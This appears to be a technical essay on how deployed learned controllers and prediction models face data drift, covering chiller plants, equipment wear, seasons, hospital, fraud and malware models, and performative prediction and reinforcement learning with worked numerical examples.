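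In the trial, the learned controller exploited a mismatch between sensors. The supply water had to stay at or below 45°F, as measured by a master sensor in the supply pipe, while each chiller used its own outlet sensor to reach its target temperature. The outlet sensor read 2°F higher than the master sensor, so a target of 45°F gave a master reading of 43°F. The controller learned to set the target to 47°F, which brought the master reading to exactly 45°F and saved energy.

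Luo and colleagues count this as one of the controller's improvements, and it was one if the master sensor was accurate. If the outlet sensor was accurate instead, the water was 2°F too warm. The learned target can also suddenly become wrong if a technician corrects the outlet sensor to match an accurate master sensor. A target of 47°F then produces water at 47°F until the controller adjusts to the new readings.

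Recalibration also leaves a log in which the same reading can correspond to two different water temperatures. In the worked example, a reading of 43.5°F corresponds to water at 45°F just before the recalibration and at 43.5°F just after it. An operator who knows the date and size of the jump can correct the records made shortly before it. Records from earlier in the drift need smaller corrections that are harder to work out, although a forecast of the sensor's offset could help. Luo and colleagues also found sensors stuck on a single value. If the supply sensor sticks at 43°F, its reading passes both checks whatever the water temperature.

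### Later deployments

Companies now sell this kind of control. In 2023 Trane Technologies introduced a service powered by BrainBox AI, a Canadian firm whose software was running in more than 14,000 commercial buildings by late 2024, according to ACHR News' *Trane Plans to Acquire BrainBox AI* (2024). Trane bought the firm in January 2025. In August 2026, Trane Technologies (2026) announced savings of up to 19% in early tests of a controller that plans ahead with a learned forecasting model. Jim Gao, who had worked with DeepMind on cooling Google's data centres, later co-founded Phaidra, which sells AI control for data centres. But *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026), a review of the field, finds that evidence from deployments has not kept pace with the algorithms for cooling control.

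One detailed account comes from offline reinforcement learning. In *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained policies for two server rooms in a large commercial data centre in China. They used 20 months of logs from one room and 15 from the other, about 320,000 records in all, with no trial and error or simulator. The policies set the fan speed and water valve of each air-cooling unit every five minutes.

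The logs came from conventional controllers and covered a narrow range of actions. Zhan and colleagues wanted a policy that could handle situations outside that range. As a physical constraint, they trained one model to predict changes forwards in time and another to predict them backwards, and penalised disagreement between the two. They also penalised the policy for choosing actions far from the recorded ones. The physical constraint can improve predictions for unfamiliar states, but the models still learn thermal behaviour from the plant as it was when the logs were recorded.

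The experiments ran at intervals from January to December 2024 and totalled more than 2,000 hours. The data centre's operator first allowed the policy to control four units per room, then six, then all of them. The reported savings of 14–21% are reductions in the ratio of the air-cooling units' electricity use to the servers'. In the first room, this ratio fell from 4.32% under conventional control to 3.40% with the policy controlling every unit. The 21% saving therefore equals about 0.9% of the servers' consumption. The ratio excludes the chillers that supply the cold water, so this saving is not comparable with the savings of 9% and 13% for whole chiller plants.

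In addition, the conventional ratio was measured on 6 May and the policy's on 11–12 November, so any fouling, cleaning or repair in between is part of the difference. Zhan and colleagues partly address this by recording the switch from the conventional controllers to the policy. The ratio fell clearly in both rooms at the switch, while the temperature of the incoming water stayed stable. This supports the claim of a saving but does not establish its exact size. In a longer comparison, the policy controlled four units for 14 days in June and the conventional controllers ran them for the next 14 days. The policy used less energy at every level of server load.

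Zhan and colleagues observed no breach of the temperature limits during the 2,000 hours. This is encouraging, but it doesn't rule out rare breaches. If breaches occurred at random, once every four weeks of operation on average, about 5% of 2,000-hour runs would still have none. This calculation assumes that the risk stays constant, but the risk may change as the equipment ages.

Conservative Q-learning is a pessimistic algorithm, but on a test system with 22 servers it broke the temperature limit while keeping energy use low. Zhan and colleagues used a stricter limit in this test than in the data centre, so the log may have contained temperatures above it. In that case, the premise that the data contain only safe states would have been false from the start.

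Zhan and colleagues showed that the policy responds quickly when server loads rise or fall sharply. But server power is one of the policy's inputs, so a change in load is a change of state, not a change in how the room behaves. For slower changes, they suggest collecting new data every few months and retraining. They do not measure how much a policy's performance declines between retrainings.

### Wear caused by use

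Gathering data can wear out the machine that the data describe. Chin and colleagues taught a robot with three soft fingers to turn a knob, using only trials on the real hardware. They completed increasingly long runs, the longest lasting 3.76 days without a break. In the next run, one finger failed at a hinge after 10,714 movements of about five seconds each and pushed itself out of its housing. By then the robot had operated for about a week in total. A longer log from such a robot has more records, but it also covers more stages of wear, and a replacement finger may bend differently.

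Wear can also change the effect of an action. In *Fault-Tolerant Control of Degrading Systems with On-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, Ahmed, Quiones-Grueiro and Biswas (2020) simulated the fuel system of a cargo plane whose ageing left engine begins to burn more fuel. Keeping the valves between the tanks closed would balance the plane if both engines were equally good, but with the worn engine the left tanks drain faster and the plane's centre of gravity moves to the right. Ahmed and colleagues warn that learning from records made under earlier conditions can produce a worse policy or fail to settle on one.

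A new policy can speed up these changes. Suppose the operators ran a compressor at load $u_0$ and the learned policy runs it at load $u$. If wear grows with the power $p$ of the load, and the change $\eta$ in transition probabilities grows in proportion to wear, then a guarantee that would have lasted $T_0$ days under the operators lasts

$$T = T_0 \left(\frac{u_0}{u}\right)^p$$

days under the policy. Take a guarantee that would have lasted 40 days. If $p = 1$, doubling the load cuts it to 20 days. The standard formula for the life of ball bearings uses $p = 3$, and with that value a load only 20% higher cuts it to 23 days. An expiry date based on how fast the plant aged under the old operators is then too late.

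Equipment also wears most where the policy is most active. *Space-Sampled Value Decay* (Störck, Hartmann and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of factory transport systems in which independent carts run on a track. Bearings and rollers wear slowly, and unevenly because some carts do much more work than others. If a learned policy favours one route, that route will age faster than it did when the data was logged. This brings the system closer to the coupling bound's worst case, in which the policy always encounters the most changed part.

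The usual objectives give a policy little incentive to avoid wear. The controller in the chiller trial was rewarded for saving energy and predicted 15 minutes ahead, while the equipment aged over months. Zhan and colleagues use a discount factor of 0.99 per step. With five-minute steps, a repair bill due in a month counts for less than $10^{-37}$ of the same bill today. An energy-saving policy might therefore run the most efficient chiller almost continuously until wear makes it less efficient than another.

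Explicit limits can prevent some of this. In the trial, no chiller could switch on and off more than once every two hours, and the chillers had to share the running time in set proportions over several weeks. Luo and colleagues let the existing controls decide the order in which chillers started, because the effects of that order took much longer to appear than those of the other settings. Such limits protect the equipment and keep the plant closer to its recorded behaviour for longer.

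A trial that switches controllers on alternate days cannot detect this wear. If the learned policy wears down a compressor on Monday, the old rules run the same worn compressor on Tuesday, and both controllers then use more energy. The difference in their energy use may stay the same while the plant deteriorates. To measure the wear each controller causes, engineers would need two similar machines, one for each controller, but Störck and colleagues point out that only a single copy of most industrial systems is available.

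## What do seasons and changing human behaviour do to data coverage?

A plant's surroundings change even when its equipment and sensors stay the same. Outdoor temperatures follow a yearly cycle, tenants change their working hours, and a pandemic can empty a building within a week. A long log can cover only some of these changes.

A log can cover seasonal change. Suppose the transition probabilities vary over the year but repeat every year. If a designer adds the day of the year to the state, the probabilities for each state and action are fixed again, and a full year of data includes every day. The operators must still have used the relevant actions in each season. One year of data also includes only one winter. A log with one record every five minutes collects about 26,000 records in three winter months, and the pessimism penalty treats them as independent draws, but if that winter was mild,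 they provide little information about a harsh one.

This method does not work when behaviour follows a trend. Suppose more tenants work late each year, so the building warms up slightly faster at 6 p.m. than it did the year before. Adding the calendar date to the state would again make the transition probabilities fixed for each date. But the policy will run only on dates after the log ends, which have zero probability under the data distribution, so the coverage ratio is infinite however long the log is. A break, such as a sudden move to home working, causes the same problem because the log has no records from after it. Engineers can extrapolate a trend, but they are then relying on an assumption about its shape rather than on data coverage.

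Seasonal changes and long-term trends can occur together. *Performance Drift in Machine Learning Models for Cardiac Surgery Risk Prediction* reports seasonal swings in the models' performance on top of a slow overall decline. The two cannot be told apart in a log that runs only from January to June, since a rising cooling load could come from the approach of summer or from lasting growth. Comparing one June with the next takes more than a year of data.

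### Ten thousand records and no winter

Suppose a controller's state consists of the cooling load and the chilled-water temperature. One state-action pair, a 40% load with water at 6°C and the cooling-tower fans at full speed, appears 10,000 times in the log, always in summer. With two possible actions and the same 10% failure probability as before, the pessimism penalty is only about 0.03, so the learner treats the action as well understood.

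On a freezing day, the load and the water temperature can be the same as on a warmer day, but running the fans at full speed may cool the condenser water so far that the compressor shuts down. The log contains no such shutdown because the operators always slowed the fans in winter. A support check also passes the action, because the log includes full fan speed at that load and water temperature from warmer days.

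Adding the season to the state reveals the gap, but it also splits every other count:

| State-action pair | Records in summer | Records in winter | Penalty, seasons pooled | Penalty in summer | Penalty in winter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% load, fans at full speed | 10,000 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.03 | No records |
| 70% load, fans at half speed | 200 | 200 | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| 90% load, fans at half speed | 10 | 10 | 0.66 | 0.94 | 0.94 |

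Splitting a count evenly into $k$ parts multiplies the penalty by $\sqrt{k}$. Splitting by month multiplies it by about 3.5. Splitting further by day or night and by weekday or weekend makes 48 parts and multiplies the original penalty by almost 7. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, a penalty of 0.94 cancels nearly any estimate, so the learner will avoid actions that it could have used safely all year.

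Measuring the underlying cause usually works better than using a calendar label. If the season matters because it changes the temperature of the condenser water, the designer can add that temperature to the state and leave the season out. The learner can then use records from a warm day in April to decide what to do on a warm day in February. The designer has to know what the season changes and have a sensor for it. Changes in people's habits are harder to handle this way, because no sensor in a building measures when its tenants intend to go home.

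### Errors that return every year

Most field evidence on this kind of drift comes from predictors, which estimate an outcome but do not choose actions. Testing them on later data shows how quickly their training data goes out of date. A policy trained on the same data inherits the resulting errors, which can build up over many steps.

In *Temporal quality degradation in AI models* (2022), Vela, Sharp and colleagues trained four standard kinds of model on 32 datasets about weather, flight delays, share prices and hospital waiting times. They trained each model on a year of data ending on a random date and tested it on data from a later random date. Performance declined as the model aged in 91% of the 128 combinations of model and dataset. They had left out datasets with abrupt changes, so obvious breaks did not cause the declines.

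Some prediction errors rose and fell in a 365-day cycle. These included errors in predicting flight delays and waiting times, even though the predictions were for less than an hour ahead and the data had no visible seasonal pattern. In one comparison on weather data, a neural network's errors had a stronger yearly cycle, with higher peaks, when it was trained on three months of data than when it was trained on a full year. A longer training period covers more of the cycle but also includes more outdated records.

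Vela and colleagues argue that drift in the data cannot fully explain this decline with age. On one weather dataset, a simple linear model stayed accurate for years, while a neural network began to fail after about one year. But a fixed model's average error can change only if the data change, so the comparison is better evidence that some models are more sensitive than others to the same drift, including drift too subtle to see in a plot.

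### Hospitals before and during the pandemic

Hospital data collected before the COVID-19 pandemic did not cover the changes it brought. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted alerts from a widely used program that warns of sepsis. The share of patients with an alert on a given day rose from 9% three weeks before each health system's first COVID-19 case to 21% three weeks after it. The University of Michigan switched the alerts off in April 2020 after nurses complained that there were too many.

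Part of the increase came from a change in who was in hospital. Hospitals cancelled planned operations, and the number of patients fell from 10,159 to 6,634. The share would have risen to 14% even if the number of daily alerts had stayed at 953, but that number also rose by 410.

Wong and colleagues did not measure whether the alerts were correct. They point out that even a correct alert might not have led to the right treatment, because many hospitals had designed their sepsis procedures for bacterial infections. A treatment policy learned from earlier sepsis records could have the same problem, because a COVID-19 patient's vital signs might resemble those in the records while the recorded treatments would have different effects.

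Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, studied an algorithm that the US Veterans Health Administration uses to estimate each patient's risk of hospitalisation or death within 90 days. They used the version trained on 2016 data to recalculate scores for more than five million veterans a year. They found no significant drift between the 2016 and 2018 scores. But by 2020, the share of high-risk patients who were later hospitalised or died had fallen from 18.3% to 14.3%.

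These outcomes became rarer among all veterans, falling from 3.76% to 2.97%. That change alone would have reduced the share of high-risk patients who had them from 18.3% to about 14.5%, which is almost the whole observed drop. The drop therefore does not mean that the algorithm had become worse at ranking patients. In both years it placed about a tenth of patients in the high-risk group, and that group contained about 48% of those who later went into hospital or died. The high-risk group still contained about 18,000 more false alarms than before.

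### Gradual changes in habits and tastes

Online platforms have much larger logs, but those logs go out of date too. Ovchinnikov, Smirnov and colleagues (2026), in *Long-History User Transformers for Real-Time Ad Ranking*, describe a system that the Russian company Yandex uses to predict clicks on advertisements. One part summarises each user's history, and the summaries can be several days old when used. In tests on later data, using five-day-old summaries reduced the system's improvement in prediction by 0.38 percentage points. Using a six-month-old version of the model that produces the summaries reduced it by 3.40 points.

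Ovchinnikov and colleagues conclude that regular retraining matters much more than fresh summaries, but the two delays they compare differ greatly in length. If the losses build up evenly, a day's delay in the summaries causes about four times as much loss as a day's delay in retraining. The summaries, which are part of the state, and the model, which contains the learned relation between the state and the click, go out of date at different rates.

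Training on more historical data does not solve the problem. In *Drift Happens*, Holzinger and Colletti (2026) used school portraits from 1905 to 2013, Amazon reviews from 2014 to 2023, and summaries of scientific papers from 2000 to 2025. They trained each model on all the data up to a certain date and tested it on later periods. Performance declined as the gap between training and testing widened. The models that were most accurate on their own period declined fastest, because they relied on details that change, such as hairstyles or clothing in the portraits.

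Models built on encoders pretrained on large general collections of images or text were less accurate at first but declined more slowly. Holzinger and Colletti attribute this to the encoders' coarser, more stable representations. Better data coverage may also contribute, because the portraits end in 2013 and encoders such as CLIP were trained on web images collected after that, which probably include the styles of the test periods.

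A fraud detector's performance can change much faster. *Dual-Stream LLM-Guided Reward Design for Reject-Inference-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives monthly results for an online payment system's existing detector. At the setting intended to catch 80% of fraud, its score was 61.27% in April and 19.27% in May. An average over several months would hide this drop, and a four-month test is too short to tell whether it was seasonal.

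*Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (2026) reports a steadier decline for another fraud detector over four later periods. The detector's F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of fraud caught, fell from 0.27 to 0.20. The area under its precision-recall curve, which summarises the share of alarms that are correct at different detection rates, fell by 46%. This area normally shrinks when fraud becomes rarer, but the fraud rate dropped by only about a tenth during the steepest part of the decline, from 3.49% to 3.13%, so rarer fraud probably explains only a small part of the decline.

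### People who try to get past a filter

Most shoppers change their habits without thinking about a fraud filter, but people who want to get past the filter look for its weak points. Their behaviour therefore shifts towards the kinds of fraud it is worst at catching.

Good average data coverage is weak protection against people who can search for the gaps. Suppose a filter catches 99% of the possible variants of a malicious program. An attacker who picks a variant at random gets through 1% of the time. An attacker who can test random variants against the filter needs about 100 attempts on average to find one that works, and can then use it every time. The share of attacks that get through can rise from 1% towards 100% even if the filter and the set of possible variants stay the same.

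Android malware provides a long record of this contest. For *LAMDA*, Haque, Hossain and colleagues (2025) collected about a million apps from 2013 to 2025 and trained detectors on those from 2013 and 2014. Their best detector missed under 2% of the malicious apps from months in those years that it had not been trained on, but 51% of those from 2016–17 and 64% of those from 2018–25. False alarms stayed below 3%, probably because harmless apps changed less. Performance partly recovered on apps from 2019 to 2022 before falling again.

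Haque and colleagues consider evasion the main cause, but changes in Android and in developers' habits also contributed, and the experiment does not separate these effects. *McNdroid* (2026) covers the same years and adds information about how each app behaves when it runs and how its functions call one another. Over long gaps, combining these kinds of information worked better than using the best single kind, but performance still declined.

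Detectors can stay accurate over shorter periods. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) describes a detector trained on the first three months of a 14-month collection of Windows malware. Its AUROC, the chance that it rates a random malicious file above a random harmless one, never fell below 0.9986 in the later months. But the share of a month's malware that came from families missing from the training data grew from 1.3% to 18%. The detector caught 70–96% of this new malware, depending on the month, compared with 97–99% of malware from known families. A threshold chosen to flag 0.1% of harmless files as malicious flagged 0.62% in one month.

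Safety filters for language models can also become less effective as people change their behaviour. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) trained a filter on attempts to bypass a language model's safeguards made during one month of 2023. The share of attempts it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over the following nine months. Weekly retraining on the filter's own labels prevented most of this increase, because new methods appeared gradually and resembled older ones. However, Piet and colleagues assumed that the attackers did not know about the filter or adapt to it. Their result therefore measures changes in the methods people used against the language model, and the share of missed attempts could rise faster if attackers deliberately tried to evade the filter.

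### Models that held up, and decay that was only apparent

Some medical models kept working for years after training. In *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, Cabanillas Silva, Sun and colleagues (2024) studied models that predict delirium, sepsis and acute kidney injury in two German hospitals. They trained the models on data up to 2017 or 2018 and tested them on data up to 2021. AUROC did not change significantly for any condition, and alerts did not surge during the pandemic.

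A model's AUROC can stay stable even when its probabilities are inaccurate. If a model doubles every patient's estimated risk, the patients stay in the same order, so the AUROC doesn't change. But a safety limit such as "no more than a 5% risk" depends on calibration, the match between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies.

Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, found this difference at an emergency department in Western Australia. They trained a model on visits from 2016 and 2017 to predict which patients would need admission, and tested it on visits from 2018 to 2023. Its AUROC averaged 0.875 in the later years, slightly above the 0.860 in the training period. But its forecasts of the number of beds needed each day, which were almost exact in the training period, were wrong by an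 average of 7.4 beds in the later years. Some of that increase was to be expected even without drift, because the earlier forecasts were tested on the data used to build the model. Models retrained every three or six months were still wrong by 4 to 4.5 beds.

Changes in the data can also partly cancel out. *Temporal Heterogeneity of Factors Associated with Intra-ICU Mortality* examined intensive-care records from Silesia in Poland between 2010 and 2020. Of 37 links between patients' characteristics and death, 15 changed significantly between the earlier and later years, even after adjustment for other factors. A model with fixed weights still ranked later patients by risk as well as it had ranked earlier ones. It overestimated deaths in the last fifth of the data, but re-estimating the baseline risk could correct this without retraining the whole model.

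In other cases the decline comes largely from the performance measure. *A machine learning framework for predicting healthcare insurance claim denials* reports that the area under the precision-recall curve fell from 0.881 over the first month of testing to 0.777 over the whole year. The share of claims that insurers refused also fell, from 44.8% to 33.0%, which lowers this measure even if the model ranks claims equally well. AUROC, which does not depend on that share, fell by only 0.035.

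Hospital staff can also change how they record an outcome. In the German study, calibration shifted for delirium and sepsis but not for kidney injury. The labels for delirium and sepsis came from diagnosis codes assigned at discharge, while those for kidney injury came from standard clinical criteria. A change in coding could explain this pattern, although kidney injury was also much more common, so chance affected its results less.

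Changes in record-keeping can cause errors when they affect a model's inputs. Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, followed four unchanged medical AI systems for 18 to 24 months after hospitals began using them. In a system that predicted whether a patient would need intensive care, the calibration slope fell from 1.01 to 0.71. A slope of 1 is ideal, and a lower one means that high predictions are too high and low predictions too low. Calibration declined most when measurements were missing or late, and the decline had little association with changes in patient demographics. These correlations do not prove that missing or late data caused the decline.

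Nestor (2019), in *Feature Robustness in Non-stationary Health Records*, gives a clearer example from MIMIC, a widely used database of hospital records. After the hospital changed its record-keeping system in 2008, the AUROC of a model that predicted deaths fell by 0.29. It fell by only 0.06 when the researchers first grouped the raw data fields into medical concepts chosen by experts. Most of the loss therefore came from how the model represented the records rather than from changes in the patients' illnesses.

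## What happens when the deployed system itself changes the world?

Pandemics, new fashions and new record-keeping software change a system from outside, but a deployed policy can also make its own data out of date. Suppose the operators of an office building saved electricity by letting the rooms run cold on about 2% of winter mornings. The log shows no harm from this, so a learned policy lets the rooms run cold on 90% of winter mornings. Tenants who put up with the occasional cold morning now buy electric heaters and leave them on all day. By the afternoon, rooms warm up faster than they ever did in the log.

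The policy took only actions that the operators had also taken. But a support constraint limits which actions a policy may choose in each state, not how often it may choose them. Tenants react to how often their offices are cold, so a policy that satisfies the constraint can still change their behavior.

### New states and a new world

A new policy encounters situations at different rates than the operators did. It encounters cold mornings about 45 times as often, so the coverage ratio is around 45 and the learner needs a larger log to estimate the effects of cold mornings well. The theory of data coverage accounts for this, because each cold morning in the log is still accurate evidence of what a cold morning leads to.

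The heaters, by contrast, change the transition probabilities. A larger log from the operators' years would not help, because the tenants had no heaters then. Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2023) point out in *Performative Reinforcement Learning* that research on offline reinforcement learning has mostly dealt with worlds that the policy does not change.

Conditioning on a system's actions accounts for only some of the ways it changes the world. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) describes a bank that charges higher interest to applicants with a high predicted risk of default. The higher rate makes default more likely. A model that predicts default from the applicant alone misses this effect, but the bank could predict default for each interest rate. In reinforcement learning terms, the rate is an action, and its effect is already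 included in $P(s' \mid s, a)$. But applicants may also learn how the bank scores them and change their payment patterns to look safer. The same recorded features then describe different people, and conditioning on the interest rate does not fix that.

The coupling bound shows roughly how large the damage could be. Suppose a complete switch from warm to cold mornings would change the transition probabilities by $\eta = 0.001$, and smaller switches would change them in proportion. Going from 2% to 90% cold mornings then gives $\eta = 0.00088$, so the risk over 100 steps can rise by up to 8.8 percentage points. Going from 2% to 10% can raise it by at most 0.8 points. A designer can therefore limit this kind of drift by keeping the policy close to how often the operators took each action, but this would give up most of the savings.

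### Predictions that change what they predict

Economists encountered this problem first. *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) recounts that Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that a published economic forecast would change the economy and so invalidate itself. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that a forecast can still be correct after people react to it. Suppose a candidate would get 30% of the vote if the forecast were zero, and each extra point in the forecast adds half a point to the result. A forecast of 60% then produces a result of 60%. A forecast that matches its own result exists whenever the result varies continuously with the forecast.

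Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, brought the idea into machine learning. Let $\theta$ stand for a model's parameters. The distribution map $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ gives the distribution of features and outcomes that follows once an organisation deploys that model. The map is $\varepsilon$-sensitive if

$$W\big(\mathcal{D}(\theta), \mathcal{D}(\theta')\big) \le \varepsilon\, \lVert \theta - \theta' \rVert$$

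for every pair of models. Here $W$ is the Wasserstein distance, the least average distance by which one would have to move the data points to turn one distribution into the other. A sensitivity of zero gives the ordinary case in which the model has no influence. The map itself stays fixed, so deploying the same model twice must give the same data. Passive drift is therefore left out.

With $\ell(z;\theta)$ as the model's loss on a data point $z$, Perdomo and colleagues distinguish two goals:

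$$\theta_{\text{stable}} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta_{\text{stable}})}\, \ell(z;\theta), \qquad \theta_{\text{optimal}} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta)}\, \ell(z;\theta).$$

A stable model has the lowest loss on the data its deployment produces, so retraining on those data returns the same model. An optimal model has the lowest loss when we evaluate each model on the data its own deployment would produce.

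Their coin example shows the difference. A signal $X$, either $+1$ or $-1$, comes with each toss, and a forecaster announces a chance of heads of $\frac12 + \theta X$. The true chance is $\frac12 + cX + \varepsilon\theta X$, so a bolder forecast makes the coin more biased. The stable model is $\theta = c/(1-\varepsilon)$ and the optimal one is $\theta = c/(1-2\varepsilon)$. With $c = 0.2$ and $\varepsilon = 0.2$:

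| Model | $\theta$ | Forecast of heads when $X = +1$ | Actual frequency | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained before deployment | 0.20 | 70% | 74% | 0.194 |
| Stable | 0.25 | 75% | 75% | 0.188 |
| Optimal | 0.33 | 83% | 77% | 0.183 |

The optimal model makes exaggerated forecasts. They are wrong on average, but they make the coin easier to predict, which lowers the total error. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this steering, as opposed to learning. A bank could also steer, by setting loan terms that make risky borrowers almost certain to default. "Optimal" in this theory means having the lowest loss, and a loss that measures only prediction error does not account for what happens to the borrowers.

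### Policies that change their own world

Mandal and colleagues extend these definitions to reinforcement learning. Deploying a policy $\pi$ creates a decision process with transition probabilities $P_\pi$ and rewards $r_\pi$. A policy is stable if no other policy would earn more reward in the decision process it creates. A policy is optimal if it earns the most reward when each policy is evaluated in its own decision process.

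They show the gap with one state and two actions, which could stand for running pump A or pump B. Let $\theta$ be pump A's share of the running time. Pump A earns $0.5 - 0.2\theta$ and pump B earns $0.5 + 0.2\theta$, so each earns less the more it runs. Pump B earns at least as much as pump A at every $\theta$, so a stable policy is to run pump B all the time, which earns 0.5 per step. Running pump A a quarter of the time would earn 0.525. Retraining does not find this mixture because each round compares the pumps' earnings under the current policy.

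To make repeated retraining converge, Mandal and colleagues subtract a penalty from the reward. The penalty has weight $\lambda$ and favours policies that spread their time evenly over state-action pairs. With $S$ states, reward sensitivity $\varepsilon_r$ and transition sensitivity $\varepsilon_p$, they prove convergence if

$$\lambda > \frac{12\, S^{3/2}\,(2\varepsilon_r + 5S\varepsilon_p)}{(1-\gamma)^4}.$$

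For ten states, $\gamma = 0.99$, $\varepsilon_p = 0.001$ and fixed rewards, the penalty weight $\lambda$ must exceed 1.9 billion. If each step earns at most 1, the total discounted reward is at most 100, so the penalty far outweighs it. The resulting policy would spread its visits about as evenly as the world allows, including over actions that the operators avoided, which pessimism would discourage.

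Much smaller penalties can be enough in practice. Mandal and colleagues tested the method on a small grid where one agent steers towards a goal and others can overrule its moves. With $\lambda = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, retraining failed to settle when the other agents reacted very sharply to small changes in the first agent's policy. When they reacted more gently, retraining settled as long as $\lambda$ was large enough.

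The method also needs data that a fixed log cannot supply. After each deployment, the learner has records only from the policy it just ran, in the world that policy created. Mandal and colleagues therefore assume overlap, meaning that the best policy for the new world visits any state-action pair at most $B$ times as often as the deployed policy does. This is the coverage ratio again, but it must not exceed $B$ whichever policy the learner deploys. In the office building, the best response to the heaters might be to cool the rooms on winter afternoons. If the deployed policy never does that, the new records contain nothing about it.

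People also take time to react. In *Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments* (2024), Rank, Triantafyllou and colleagues model a world that depends in each round on the current policy and on the previous round's world. They simulate this with a second agent that closes a fixed fraction of the remaining gap between its current and new behaviour each round. If it closes half of the gap each time, 87.5% of the change is complete after three rounds, compared with only 39% if it closes 15%. A trial of the cold-morning policy that ended after a few weeks could therefore miss most of the heaters.

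Rank and colleagues compare retraining after every round with waiting several rounds and using only the latest data. They propose a third method, which waits but combines data from all the rounds since the last update, giving recent rounds more weight. In their main setting, the three rounds supply 30%, 33% and 37% of the data. Over 20 trials this method settled fastest, whether the second agent adapted quickly or slowly. They measured how close each policy was to those at the end of its own run, which shows how soon the policy stopped changing but not how good or safe it was. Waiting makes the overlap assumption harder to meet, because the deployed policy's data must cover the future best policy in every round used.

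### Feedback in hospitals, schools and policing

Doctors often use predictions to decide whom to treat. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical cancer centre that gives radiotherapy to all its end-stage patients and wants to treat fewer. The centre builds a model that predicts six-month survival from tumour growth rate, then gives radiotherapy only to the patients with the best predicted survival, who have slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre withdraws it from the patients it helps most.

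Suppose there are 100 patients of each kind, and the treatment does nothing for slow-growing tumours:

| | Survivors when everyone gets radiotherapy | Survivors when only slow-growing tumours get it |
|---|---|---|
| 100 patients with slow-growing tumours | 60 | 60 |
| 100 patients with fast-growing tumours | 40 | 20 |
| AUROC of the model | 0.60 | 0.71 |

Twenty more patients die, yet the model becomes better at telling survivors from non-survivors. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a class of models behaves this way, assuming that doctors previously treated either everyone or no one and that the model divides patients into two groups. In simulations for the 2023 version of their paper, such harmful models sometimes gained more than 0.1 in AUROC even when treatment effects were not extreme.

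The example is a weaker objection to offline reinforcement learning than it seems. A patient with a fast-growing tumour still has a 40% chance of surviving with radiotherapy and a 20% chance without it, so the transition probabilities have not changed. The centre's mistake was to predict survival from the patient alone. A learner that recorded treatments as actions could have estimated both chances if the log had included untreated patients. But the centre had treated everyone, so its log had no support for leaving a patient untreated.

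The new treatment rule also prevents some data from being collected. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. A model trained on records from 2015–20 gives a patient with severe lung failure and an earlier stem-cell transplant a 9% chance of survival. The hospital offers ECMO only above 10%, so the patient does not get it and dies. When the hospital retrains the model on records from 2020–25, the estimate for such patients falls to 0%. ECMO might have improved, but the hospital has no recent records of using it on them.

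Feedback can also make a correct prediction look wrong. Balcarcel and colleagues describe a model that warns of dangerously low blood pressure in patients with sepsis. Doctors respond with fluids and hydrocortisone, and the blood pressure often stays up. Suppose a group of patients has a 40% risk without treatment and a 20% risk with it, and doctors treat whenever the predicted risk is above 30%. A model retrained on the treated patients predicts 20%, so doctors stop treating and the risk returns to 40%. The next model predicts 40%, and doctors start treating again.

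These clinical cases are constructed examples, although the treatments and decision rules are realistic. Field data on feedback come from schools in Wisconsin, which use a model to find pupils at risk of not graduating. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, cite an analysis of these schools in which the chance of graduating jumps for pupils whose predicted chance falls below the cutoff for extra help. If the help caused the jump, predicting that a pupil may not graduate makes that outcome less likely, which is what the schools want. Such a jump also breaks the assumption of a small sensitivity, because a tiny change in a prediction near the cutoff decides whether a pupil gets help.

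A predictive policing system can change crime records even when the amount of crime stays the same. Suppose two districts each have 100 burglaries a month, and the police record 60% of them where they patrol and 20% elsewhere. By chance, last month's records show slightly more burglaries in the first district, so a model sends every patrol there. The next records show 60 burglaries in the first district and 20 in the second. A model retrained on these records will keep sending patrols to the first district, although the two districts are identical. The patrols have changed what the learner's measurements mean, which breaks the fourth premise of the safety argument. Perdomo and colleagues also mention that patrols may have the opposite effect by deterring the predicted crime, which would make the prediction wrong.

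### When retraining settles down

Engineers usually answer such problems by retraining. The original theory of performative prediction gives a condition under which this converges. Two properties of the loss matter. The first, strong convexity, is the least curvature $m$ of the loss around its minimum. The second, smoothness, is the most that the slope of the loss can change, $L$, when a data point moves by one unit. Retraining converges to a single stable model if the sensitivity satisfies

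$$\varepsilon < \frac{m}{L}.$$

The proof compares two deployed models a distance $d$ apart. Their data distributions differ by at most $\varepsilon d$, so the slopes of their average losses differ by at most $L\varepsilon d$. Because the loss curves upwards at a rate of at least $m$, the two retrained models can be at most $L\varepsilon d/m$ apart. If the ratio $L\varepsilon/m$ is below 1, each retraining brings the models closer. At a ratio of 0.5, ten retrainings shrink the distance by a factor of about 1,000. In the coin example the ratio is 0.2, and the model moves from 0.2 to 0.24, then to 0.248, approaching 0.25.

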